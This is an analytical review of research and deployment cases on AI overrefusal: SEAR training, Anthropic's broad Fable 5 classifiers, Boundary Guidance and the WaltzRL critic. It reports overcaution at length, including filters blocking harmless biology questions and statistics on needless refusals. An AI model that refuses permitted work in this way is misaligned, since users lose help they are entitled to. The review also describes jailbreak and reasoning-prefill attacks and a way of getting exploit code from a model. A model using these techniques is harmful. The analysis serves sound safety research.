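Kim and Kumar made the final model, the 1.5-billion-parameter SEAR-1.5B, by averaging the weights from four training runs. They mainly compare it with a baseline trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which used the same starting model, prompts and reward models but did not reward harmful reasoning. They averaged four runs for the baseline too.

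They measured safety as 100% minus the attack success rate, and compliance as the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts that the model didn't refuse. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, FORTRESS and a third benchmark, FalseReject. The paper plots the two rates and combines them into one score, the quadratic mean:

score = √( (safety² + compliance²) / 2 )

| Training method | Combined score |
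|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.892 |
| Competing rewards, single total | 0.910 |
| Competing rewards, separate (SEAR-1.5B) | 0.930 |

SEAR-1.5B also scored higher than TARS-7B, an earlier safety-trained model several times its size, at 0.909. About half the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from adding the competing reward, and the rest from applying it separately to the reasoning and the answer.

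The combined score does not show how much overrefusal fell. A score of 0.930 could mean 93% on both measures, or perfect safety with 85% compliance. The quadratic mean also favours unbalanced results. A model that refuses everything would score 0.71, although its Youden's J would be 0. Each method produced one averaged model, so the scores do not show how much the results vary between sets of runs.

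In another test, Kim and Kumar replaced the beginning of each model's reasoning with harmful text from a model whose safety training had been removed, then let the model continue. The table shows the average safety of the answers to two sets of harmful prompts:

| Model | ClearHarm | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| SEAR-1.5B | 0.901 | 0.815 |
| Competing rewards, single total | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.869 | 0.769 |
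| Qwen3 32B | 0.752 | 0.659 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.610 | 0.677 |

SEAR-1.5B recovered best, as expected from its training, but it beat ordinary reinforcement learning by only three to five points. The low Qwen3 scores suggest that harmful reasoning can lead these models to harmful answers. If so, their reasoning does more than justify a decision already made. The paper gives no scores for the same prompts without the inserted text, so the size of that effect is unknown.

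It is also uncertain why competing rewards would reduce overrefusal. Kim and Kumar propose that exploring harmful interpretations helps a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They found that SEAR-1.5B's reasoning stayed relevant to the prompt, and a judge model could reliably pick out which of ten prompts had produced it, so SEAR-1.5B is not simply writing generic toxic text to get the reward. But they did not test whether it answers an ambiguous request because it has considered and rejected a harmful interpretation.

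The method also creates a new risk because the model's reasoning can contain harmful content. In one example, a user supplies instructions for blackmailing someone with explicit images. SEAR-1.5B's reasoning goes through the steps and possible demands before concluding that it should not help, and its final answer is a refusal with advice for victims of blackmail. To avoid showing users the plan, a service would need to hide the reasoning or block it with a separate filter.

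## Refusals that come from separate filters: Claude Fable 5

Earlier sections mostly covered refusals that models learned in training. Other refusals come from filters, which are separate, usually smaller models that check requests, answers or both, and block what they flag. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a well-documented example because the company deliberately set its filters to block many harmless requests and later loosened some of them.

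### One model, two products

Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Mythos 5 on June 9. According to their shared system card, the two models have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5 is available to everyone and has extra filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the development of frontier language models, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its output.

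When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and the app notifies the user of the switch. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a block and a reason code by default but can set up the same fallback.

The system card reports very low overrefusal by the underlying model on topics such as user wellbeing and bias, but doesn't make the same claim about biology. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so when Fable 5 blocks a harmless request that Mythos 5 would answer, the extra filters are the likely reason.

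### Why Anthropic made the filters broad

In its launch post, Anthropic said its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Its earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic was no longer certain this was enough, partly because Fable 5 could do real scientific work. For example, it could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

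Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) says the company intentionally launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked". Developing more precise filters first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic also describes a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless but that the filter blocks anyway so that it misses fewer harmful ones.

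A simple calculation shows the logic. Let q be the probability that a request is harmful, L the cost of answering a harmful request and c the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

q · L > (1 − q) · c

If L is a million times c, the filter should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. A fallback model still gives the user an answer, which lowers c and justifies an even broader filter. The argument's weakness is that nobody can measure L well, and a large enough guess would justify blocking almost anything.

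### The suspension and the caterpillar question

On June 12, the US government applied export controls to both models. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

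Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a stricter filter. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic accepted this trade-off even though it didn't consider the technique very dangerous. It had found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it considered the behaviour routine defensive work.

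Users soon posted screenshots of blocked questions. NDTV Profit (2026) reported that Fable 5 flagged questions about how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, mitochondria, and the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. The notice users saw said that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now". The user who asked about mitochondria also got a basic answer. The screenshots show that these blocks happened, but not how often, because people rarely post ordinary answers.

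### How often the filters blocked requests

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes justified blocks, so it isn't an error rate. The rate for a particular group of users could also be much higher. If 4% of sessions concerned biology and the filter flagged all of them and no others, the average would be 4%, but biology students would be blocked every time they asked about their subject.

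An unnamed tester looked at individual subjects in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, using 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
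| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The sample is too small to establish the tester's claim that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, and the results apply only to the filter's settings at the time. But the results fit Anthropic's account of a filter that blocked biology as a topic, whether or not the question was dangerous.

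*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from larger evaluations. In tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks. Another evaluator, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Vals AI measured an accuracy of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when each block counted as a failure. People using Anthropic's apps therefore lost little on questions like these, while developers who had not set up the fallback lost more than a third of the answers.

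### Why an accurate filter still blocks many legitimate users

A much more precise filter would still block many harmless requests, because harmful ones are rare. Suppose users send a million biology questions, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter catches 99% of the harmful ones. The outcome then depends on how often it wrongly flags a harmless question:

| Harmless questions flagged | Harmful questions blocked | Harmless questions blocked | Harmless blocks per harmful block |
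|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 101 |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 1 |

With an error rate of 1%, about 99% of the people the filter blocks have done nothing wrong. Better detection would hardly change that share, because catching the last harmful question would only raise the number caught from 99 to 100.

The chance of a false block also grows over a conversation. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and the errors are independent, a user who sends 20 harmless messages has an 18% chance of at least one block. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the checks also cover files, web search results and everything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. After a switch to another model, going back to Fable 5 may trigger the filter again because the flagged request is still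 in the conversation.

### What Anthropic changed

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should allow, asked experts for feedback, used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users should now see far fewer interruptions when they ask about lab results, symptoms and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, now Opus 5.

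The update changed the filter, so it shows that a developer can remove many needless refusals without retraining the main model. But the 85% figure counts all biology fallbacks, including justified ones, so it is not an error rate. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but does not report in the announcement how many the classifier misses.

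Fable 5.1 followed in September. According to its system card, Anthropic widened the safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable in that area, yet the safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. They were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", whereas the August post's definition also includes harmless requests inside the safety margin. Under the card's definition, a wider margin could block more harmless work without adding false positives.

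Logan Kelly writes on the blog of the vendor Waxell that the newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. He also says that Fable 5.1 is now allowed to identify software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. His post is a second-hand account, so the 60% figure is less certain than Anthropic's own figures.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Opus 5.5 also has biology classifiers like Fable 5's. Life science organisations can apply for verified access with fewer restrictions. Verification addresses the base-rate problem, because harmful requests should be even rarer among vetted researchers, so a looser filter can be safe enough for them.

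### Boundary Guidance: training a model to suit its filter

Developers can also leave the filter unchanged and train the main model to write answers that the filter can classify reliably. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) proposes a method for this called Boundary Guidance, which applies to filters that check answers. The filter estimates the probability t that an answer is unsafe and blocks the answer if t is 0.5 or more.

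Rewarding the model whenever its answer passes the filter would treat an answer that scores 0.45 the same as one that scores 0.05. If the first is more detailed and a reward model gives higher rewards for detail, training will favour it. Answers then collect just below the threshold, where a small scoring error can block a harmless answer or let a harmful one through.

Ball and Haupt formalise this with two functions. The value of showing an answer, U₀(t), never rises as the score goes up, and the value of blocking it, U₁(t), never falls. The best threshold is where the two are equal. Since the system always takes the better option, its value is

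U(t) = max{ U₀(t), U₁(t) }

and this is lowest at the threshold. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −1, and the scores are accurate probabilities. Showing an answer is then worth 1 − 2t and blocking it is worth 2t − 1. At t = 0.5, both are worth 0. Showing an answer that scores 0.05 is worth 0.9, as is blocking one that scores 0.95.

The reward for training is therefore

reward = helpfulness score + |t − 0.5|

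An answer that scores 0.05 gets 0.45 from the second term, while one that scores 0.45 gets only 0.05. An answer that scores 0.95 also gets 0.45, because the filter should block it easily.

Rewarding clearly unsafe answers is questionable. The theorem shows only that the system's value does not fall as answers move away from the threshold. If blocking an answer is worth 0 whether or not it was safe, the value is the same for every score above 0.5, so making an answer more blatantly harmful gains nothing. It also increases the damage if the filter misses the answer.

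### What Boundary Guidance achieved

Ball and Haupt trained four small models with reinforcement learning on 7,880 prompts: 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. The filter was Meta's Llama Guard 2. GPT-4.1 then graded what a user would receive, using the scales from OpenAI's safe-completion study, with helpfulness from 1 to 4 and harmfulness from 0 to 3. A blocked answer got the lowest score on both. The first two columns of results average all types of prompt, and the last covers only ordinary instructions:

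| Model | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Helpfulness on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 → 2.26 | 0.27 → 0.17 | 3.14 → 2.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 → 2.75 | 0.19 → 0.04 | up 0.06 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 → 2.66 | 0.07 → 0.04 | 3.46 → 3.57 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 → 2.71 | 0.14 → 0.03 | 3.58 → 3.60 |

Harmfulness fell for every model, but helpfulness hardly changed for the three larger ones. About half of the prompts behind the averages are jailbreaks, which are much rarer in normal use, so the last column is more relevant to legitimate users. Even in that column, the gains are small and the smallest model became less helpful. The ordinary instructions are not designed to look dangerous, so the experiment provides little evidence about the borderline requests that filters most often misjudge.

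The study compares the trained models with the same models before training, but not with models rewarded only for passing the filter, so it doesn't test whether that reward pushes answers toward the threshold. Each result comes from a single training run, with answers cut off at 96 tokens.

When Ball and Haupt removed the helpfulness score and rewarded only distance from the threshold, the three larger models did about as well as before. The smallest began refusing almost everything, and its helpfulness fell from 2.13 to 1.40. A stock refusal is about as far from the threshold as an answer can get, so a method meant to prevent needless blocks can teach a model to overrefuse. Weaker filters caused a similar problem in Qwen2.5-7B, whose helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10 with ShieldGemma-2B as the filter.

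The results also depend on the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the four models trained without the helpfulness score, only the largest had become more helpful, though all four were still less harmful than before.

Another version of the reward encouraged blatantly unsafe answers to unsafe prompts, on the assumption that the filter would block them. Harmfulness rose for three of the four models, and helpfulness fell by 0.22 to 0.25 points for all four. The filter blocked 305 answers from the 14-billion-parameter model, up from 33, but still missed some harmful ones, including advice on cheating in a maths exam.

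Boundary Guidance also cannot stop blocks by filters that screen requests before they reach the model. If such a filter flags a question about caterpillars, changing how the model would answer does not prevent the block.

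## Written critique of refusals and unsafe answers: WaltzRL

A written critique describes what is wrong with an answer, so a model can remove one dangerous detail or replace a needless refusal with help, whereas a filter can only block the answer. Developers have trained models on written critiques since 2022, at first mainly to make harmful answers safe.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's early assistants often answered sensitive questions with evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) attributed this to their preference data. They had asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmless of two answers, and an evasive reply is completely harmless.

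Constitutional AI was designed to produce a model that would still decline harmful requests but explain its objections. The method starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful. Asked for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the assistant recommends an app. It then receives a fixed instruction to identify ways in which its answer is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", and writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law. Another instruction tells it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new version advises against hacking and gives those two reasons.

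Bai and colleagues wrote 16 versions of these instructions, which they called principles, and drew one at random for each revision. They collected four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, then fine-tuned a base model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers. For the reinforcement learning stage that followed, they had a model compare pairs of answers using similar principles, and trained the reward model on its choices and on human judgements of helpfulness.

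The team reports that the final model was "virtually never evasive". Crowdworkers also found it less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than a model trained on human judgements of harm. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the crowdworkers were now told to prefer explanations to evasive replies, while the older model had learned from data that rewarded evasion.

This is also not direct evidence about overrefusal, since most of the prompts were attempts to get harmful answers. Kim and Kim provide better evidence. Their models refused fewer harmless requests after training on explanations without stock refusals, and they found the same benefit when they put the examples in the prompt instead of the training data.

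### Were the critiques necessary?

Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision straight away, without a critique. Writing a critique first made small models' revisions less harmful but made hardly any difference for large models. The largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, wrote critiques that were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or exaggerated. The team kept the critique step partly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

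The critiques addressed only harm, not needless refusals. With each round of revision, answers scored higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness. Too much reinforcement learning also made the model harsh or formulaic. It began adding sentences such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though the team judged this only by reading samples.

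Many later methods also rely on written rules. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) lists several that turn rules into rewards or training data. It proposes deriving a guideline from contrasting cases instead of having people write one.

### How WaltzRL works

Critique can also be part of the deployed system. A guard model can replace the main model's answer with a fixed refusal, or it can give the main model written advice and let it answer. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) argues that advice should preserve more useful answers, because a guard that replaces answers may follow a different policy from the model it guards.

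WaltzRL, from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, applies this idea to drafts. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the *Verbalized Sampling* team) train an assistant that answers the user together with a critic that comments on the answer. Both models start as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and both are still needed after training.

In one published example, a user asks for legitimate ways to disguise the source of income. The exchange has four steps:

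1. The assistant writes a first answer. Here it says only that it can't help.
2. The critic reasons about the answer in private and gives it two true-or-false labels, "unsafe" and "overrefuse". In this case, it decides that the safety guidelines allow the topic and labels the answer as an overrefusal.
3. The critic writes feedback. It says that the assistant can safely discuss legal financial planning, and suggests describing blind trusts and offshore accounts in general terms. The assistant receives this feedback but not the reasoning or the labels.
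4. The assistant writes a new answer for the user, which explains blind trusts, offshore accounts and the need to follow tax law.

If both labels are false, the user gets the first answer unchanged. The method allows several rounds of feedback, but the experiments used at most one.

The critic's instructions list 14 kinds of forbidden content, adapted from Meta's Llama Guard filter. They allow analysis, historical context and news reporting on any topic, and give avoiding overrefusal the same importance as avoiding unsafe content. The critic therefore checks for both kinds of mistake, whereas Constitutional AI's critic checked for only one.

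### Rewarding the assistant and the critic

The assistant's reward is 1 if its answer is safe and not an overrefusal, and 0 otherwise. WildGuard, a separate classifier, labels whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. A refusal counts as an overrefusal only if the prompt came from the harmless part of the training data. Unlike OpenAI's safe-completion reward, this reward doesn't measure helpfulness, so a bare refusal of a harmful request still gets a 1.

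The critic's reward has three parts:

reward = 0.65 · improvement · label + 0.25 · label + 0.1 · format

The improvement is the assistant's reward after the feedback minus its reward before. It is 1 if the feedback turns a bad answer into a good one, 0 if nothing changes and −1 if a good answer becomes bad. The label term is 1 if both of the critic's labels match WildGuard's, and the format term is 1 if a program can read the critic's output.

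Improvement depends on how the assistant uses the feedback, so the same comment can receive a different reward as the assistant changes. Zhang and colleagues call this reward the Dynamic Improvement Reward.

Training has two stages, each with 5,000 adversarial harmful prompts and 5,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Stage 1 trains only the critic, using all three parts of the reward. Stage 2 trains both models. By then the assistant makes fewer mistakes, so a critic rewarded for correct labels could do well by calling almost everything acceptable. Stage 2 therefore drops the middle term of the reward, 0.25 · label.

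Assuming valid formatting, the critic's possible rewards include:

| What happens | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labels a needless refusal, and the revision is good | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Correctly labels a needless refusal, but the revision also refuses | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Correctly accepts a good answer | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Wrongly objects to a good answer | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Under these rules, the improvement term never penalises feedback that makes an answer worse, although the paper describes it as doing so. Only a good answer can get worse. If the critic labels a good answer correctly, the exchange ends without a revision, and if it labels the answer wrongly, the label term is 0 and cancels the penalty. In stage 2, the critic therefore gets the same reward for a false alarm as for leaving a good answer alone, and only what it learned in stage 1 and the KL penalty discourage false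 alarms.

When the team removed the label condition from the improvement term, the critic still learned to give useful feedback, but its labels became less accurate.

In stage 2, the assistant practises writing a first answer and revising it after feedback. Compared with training on both tasks, training only on first answers gave the same average attack success but one percentage point more overrefusal. Training only on revised answers gave higher rates of both.

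### Results

Zhang and colleagues measured attack success on three sets of harmful prompts (WildJailbreak, FORTRESS and StrongREJECT) and overrefusal on two sets of harmless ones (OR-Bench's hard prompts and the harmless half of FORTRESS). They compared WaltzRL with six alternatives:

| System | Attack success, average | Overrefusal, average | Overrefusal, OR-Bench | Overrefusal, FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
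| Original Llama | 26.5% | 25.7% | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Original with Llama Guard | 9.0% | 29.8% | 48.7% | 11.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, no critic | 12.2% | 8.6% | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with Llama Guard | 5.3% | 14.9% | 20.7% | 9.2% |
| Untrained critic | 13.4% | 12.7% | 18.3% | 7.0% |
| Template feedback from true labels | 7.0% | 16.6% | 28.2% | 5.0% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% | 9.9% | 5.4% |

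WaltzRL had the lowest average on both measures, but most of the reduction in overrefusal did not require a critic. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with the same reward for the assistant, lowered the average overrefusal rate from 25.7% to 8.6%, and WaltzRL lowered it by one more percentage point. The table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, so a difference of one point may be due to chance.

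Karaman and colleagues' POROver, which also used no written feedback, reduced refusals of the same OR-Bench prompts by a similar amount, though with a different model and grader.

The critic contributed much more to safety. Reinforcement learning alone reduced attack success from 26.5% to 12.2%, while WaltzRL reduced it to 3.7%. On the harmful FORTRESS prompts, the rate was 40.4% for the original model, 22.8% with reinforcement learning alone and 6.2% with WaltzRL. StrongREJECT left no room for improvement because the original Llama already resisted every prompt.

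### What Llama Guard adds and costs

Llama Guard 4 checks both the request and the answer, and if it flags either, the system returns a refusal. A filter of this kind can add refusals but not remove them. It greatly reduced attack success but increased overrefusal by 4.1 points for the original Llama and 6.3 points for the model trained with reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that filters increase overrefusal more when a model's overrefusal rate is already low. This was true on OR-Bench, where the filter added 3.4 points for the original model and 8.8 for the trained one, but not on FORTRESS, where it added 5.0 and 4.0. On OR-Bench, the trained model answered more prompts, so the filter had more answers to block, but it also blocked a larger share of them (about 10%, compared with 6%). The model had probably learned to answer some requests that the filter still classified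 as dangerous.

The trained assistant performs better with the critic than with the filter. Reinforcement learning with Llama Guard had an attack success rate of 5.3% and an overrefusal rate of 14.9%. WaltzRL had a lower attack success rate and about half the overrefusal rate.

### Why a correct label is not enough

For the template feedback, the team told the original assistant either to avoid unsafe content or to avoid overrefusing, using a stock comment chosen according to the true label of its first answer. Even with feedback based on the true labels, the assistant refused 28.2% of the OR-Bench prompts.

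Zhang and colleagues compare this with WaltzRL's 9.9% and conclude that detailed feedback is crucial. But the difference also reflects training, since WaltzRL's assistant had learned to use feedback and the assistant given the template had not. The untrained critic is a fairer comparison for the template because both were used with the same original assistant. That critic labeled only 63.9% of the OR-Bench answers correctly, yet the assistant refused just 18.3% of the prompts.

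A specific comment therefore seems more useful for undoing a refusal than a correct label alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model asked to stop refusing has to write something that looks risky, and is more likely to do so if given a reason. The feedback on disguising income also outlined an acceptable answer, which may have helped as much as the reason, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

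For safety, correct labels mattered more. The template feedback lowered the attack success rate to 7.0%, compared with 13.4% with the untrained critic. An assistant that is told its answer was unsafe can refuse without knowing why it was unsafe.

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the same asymmetry in *RISA*, a system without written critiques. RISA checks a model's first response against a score for how likely the request is to deserve a refusal. Fixed rules score the clear cases, and a small classifier that reads the model's internal state scores the others. If the model has answered a request it should have refused, RISA substitutes a stock refusal, which always works. If the model has refused needlessly, RISA prompts it to try again, and success depends on the new response.

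Chang and colleagues also show why checking the first response matters. When they applied an earlier correction method to every request, it turned correct instructions for blowing up a balloon into a refusal.

### Does training the models together help?

Zhang and colleagues measured what happens without stage 2, when the critic has been trained but the assistant is still the original Llama. Placed beside the main results, the figures are surprising:

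| System | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Overrefusal, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 39.0% | 45.3% |
| Original with untrained critic | 19.4% | 18.3% |
| Original with critic after stage 1 | 11.7% | 35.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, no critic | 13.2% | 11.9% |
| WaltzRL after both stages | 4.6% | 9.9% |

Stage 1 made the critic better at preventing unsafe answers but much worse at undoing refusals, probably because it gave feedback too rarely. The original Llama refused 45.3% of the OR-Bench prompts, but the critic gave feedback on only 29.9%, so it must have given none on at least about a third of the refusals.

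The paper compares the critic from stage 1 only with the full method, and credits the improvement to collaborative training. But stage 2 is also the first stage that trains the assistant, and reinforcement learning without a critic was enough to lower OR-Bench refusals to 11.9%. Isolating the benefit of training both models together would require training the assistant with a fixed critic.

Evidence from another field makes the benefit plausible. *CAFE* (2026) trains a single model both to answer questions using a search engine and to write feedback on its own attempts. The model's average score on seven question-answering benchmarks was the highest among the systems trained by reinforcement learning. *CAFE* argues that a critic has to keep learning as the agent improves, because the agent's mistakes change. But search questions have checkable answers, so the lesson may not fully apply to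 refusals.

### Effects on ordinary requests

WaltzRL's training included no ordinary requests, yet the assistant's general abilities hardly changed. Its accuracy went from 68.0% to 68.1% on MMLU's exam questions and from 34.8% to 33.8% on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it stayed at 37.0%.

Training may have slightly lowered the quality of the assistant's answers. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. The length-adjusted win rate was 37.2% for the original Llama, 35.9% for the trained assistant alone, and 35.3% for the trained assistant with the trained critic. Adding an untrained critic to the original model lowered its win rate to 32.2%, because the critic objected to 42.6% of the answers. The trained critic objected to only 6.7%.

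The trained critic still objected often on sensitive requests, giving feedback on 48.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts and 43.1% of the OR-Bench prompts. Only 60.6% of its OR-Bench labels were correct. The paper says training improved label accuracy, but the untrained critic had scored slightly higher on OR-Bench.

Many of the critic's mistakes on OR-Bench were probably false alarms. About 39% of its labels were wrong, but overlooked refusals can't exceed the final overrefusal rate of 9.9%, because the user still receives any refusal the critic overlooks. False alarms are expected here, since the stage 2 reward doesn't discourage them. The low final refusal rate suggests that the assistant usually kept answering after a mistaken objection, though each one required an extra round of writing.

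Zhang and colleagues say the delay from WaltzRL's critic is similar to that of existing filters, which seems optimistic. The critic has to read every answer and write out its reasoning before the user sees anything, even when it finds no problem, while a filter may only need to produce a short verdict. Kim and Kumar's competing rewards need no second model.

### How far the results can be trusted

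WildGuard supplied the training rewards and also scored the tests. If it consistently misses some kind of harmful answer, training could teach the assistant to write such answers, and the test would count them as safe. The same applies to polite non-answers that WildGuard doesn't recognise as refusals. Testing with a different judge, or with people, would show how much of the improvement is real.

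One of the published successes illustrates the second problem. A user asks for the advantages of downplaying the importance of environmental conservation, and the assistant refuses. The critic suggests a neutral reply and drafts part of it. In its revision, the assistant says that some people value conservation and others put economic growth first. This is no longer a refusal, but it doesn't answer the question either. Since the reward has no term for helpfulness, this reply scores the same as a good one.

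Another example starts with a request for code that simulates an attack on stored passwords, framed as an exercise for a character from the television series *Mr. Robot*. The critic labels the first answer unsafe, and the assistant replaces the code with a history of such attacks. The new answer attributes one of them to a group of hackers known as "forum member", which looks invented, and the reward doesn't measure factual accuracy.

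WaltzRL's training prompts and two of its five test sets came from WildJailbreak and OR-Bench. The team removed OR-Bench's hard prompts from the training data, but the same automated pipeline produced both the hard prompts and the remaining ones, so they are likely to be similar. On FORTRESS, a more independent test set, attack success fell from 40.4% to 6.2%, which is good evidence that the safety gain carries over to new prompts.

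Overrefusal on FORTRESS fell only from 6.0% to 5.4%. If the set has 500 harmless prompts, as the rounding of the results suggests, that is a difference of three prompts. The original model refused so few of these prompts that the set could not have shown a large improvement, so the FORTRESS result neither contradicts nor confirms the OR-Bench result. To confirm it, someone would have to test WaltzRL on another set of harmless prompts that the original Llama often refuses, such as requests about a subject absent from the training data.

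All the experiments used English prompts and a single 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, and the attacks were fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues argue that two models are harder to fool than one because an attacker has to get past both, but they acknowledge that attackers who adapt to a defence usually do better. They presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, but no independent replication seems to have appeared by October of that year.

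### Critique aimed at variety

The WaltzRL paper's main results and appendices don't measure how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. Every acceptable answer earns the same reward of 1, which suggests that training, at the optimum, would leave the relative odds of acceptable first answers unchanged. But in practice, training can narrow a model's outputs even when rewards are equal, and WaltzRL's KL penalty is weak (β = 0.01). The critic also tends to draft replies, which could make revised answers more alike.

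A critic that reads one answer at a time can't detect repetition across answers. Suppose an assistant suggests reading a book every time someone asks how to spend two hours at an airport. Each answer is safe, helpful and well written, so the critic has nothing to correct. It could detect the problem only if it saw several answers to the same question or was told how often the assistant gives each one.

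Bai and colleagues expected that using more principles in Constitutional AI would make the revised answers more diverse, which would help the model explore different answers during reinforcement learning. They present this as a finding in a caption, but write in the main text that they did not study it quantitatively. Adding principles made no clear difference to harmlessness.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training method in which the model receives a group of candidate answers to a prompt, each with a score and a written critique, and combines them into a better one. The purpose is to find good answers that the model would rarely produce by itself. However, the instructions tell the model to combine the best parts of all the candidates but don't tell it to make the new answer different from them, so repeated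 use could make a model's answers more similar or more varied.

The closest precedent for using critique to directly increase variety concerns demographics. Lahoti, Blumm and colleagues (2023), cited in *Prompt Optimization Across Multiple Agents for Representing Diverse Human Populations* (2025), used what they called collective critiques and self-voting to widen the range of people that language models represent. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) reuses their test, in which a model names people in various professions. Another model labels each name by nationality, ethnicity and region, and the score is the entropy of those labels.

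That measures variety in content, not just wording, but it covers only one feature of an answer. For example, a model could name scientists from twenty countries and still give them all the same biography.
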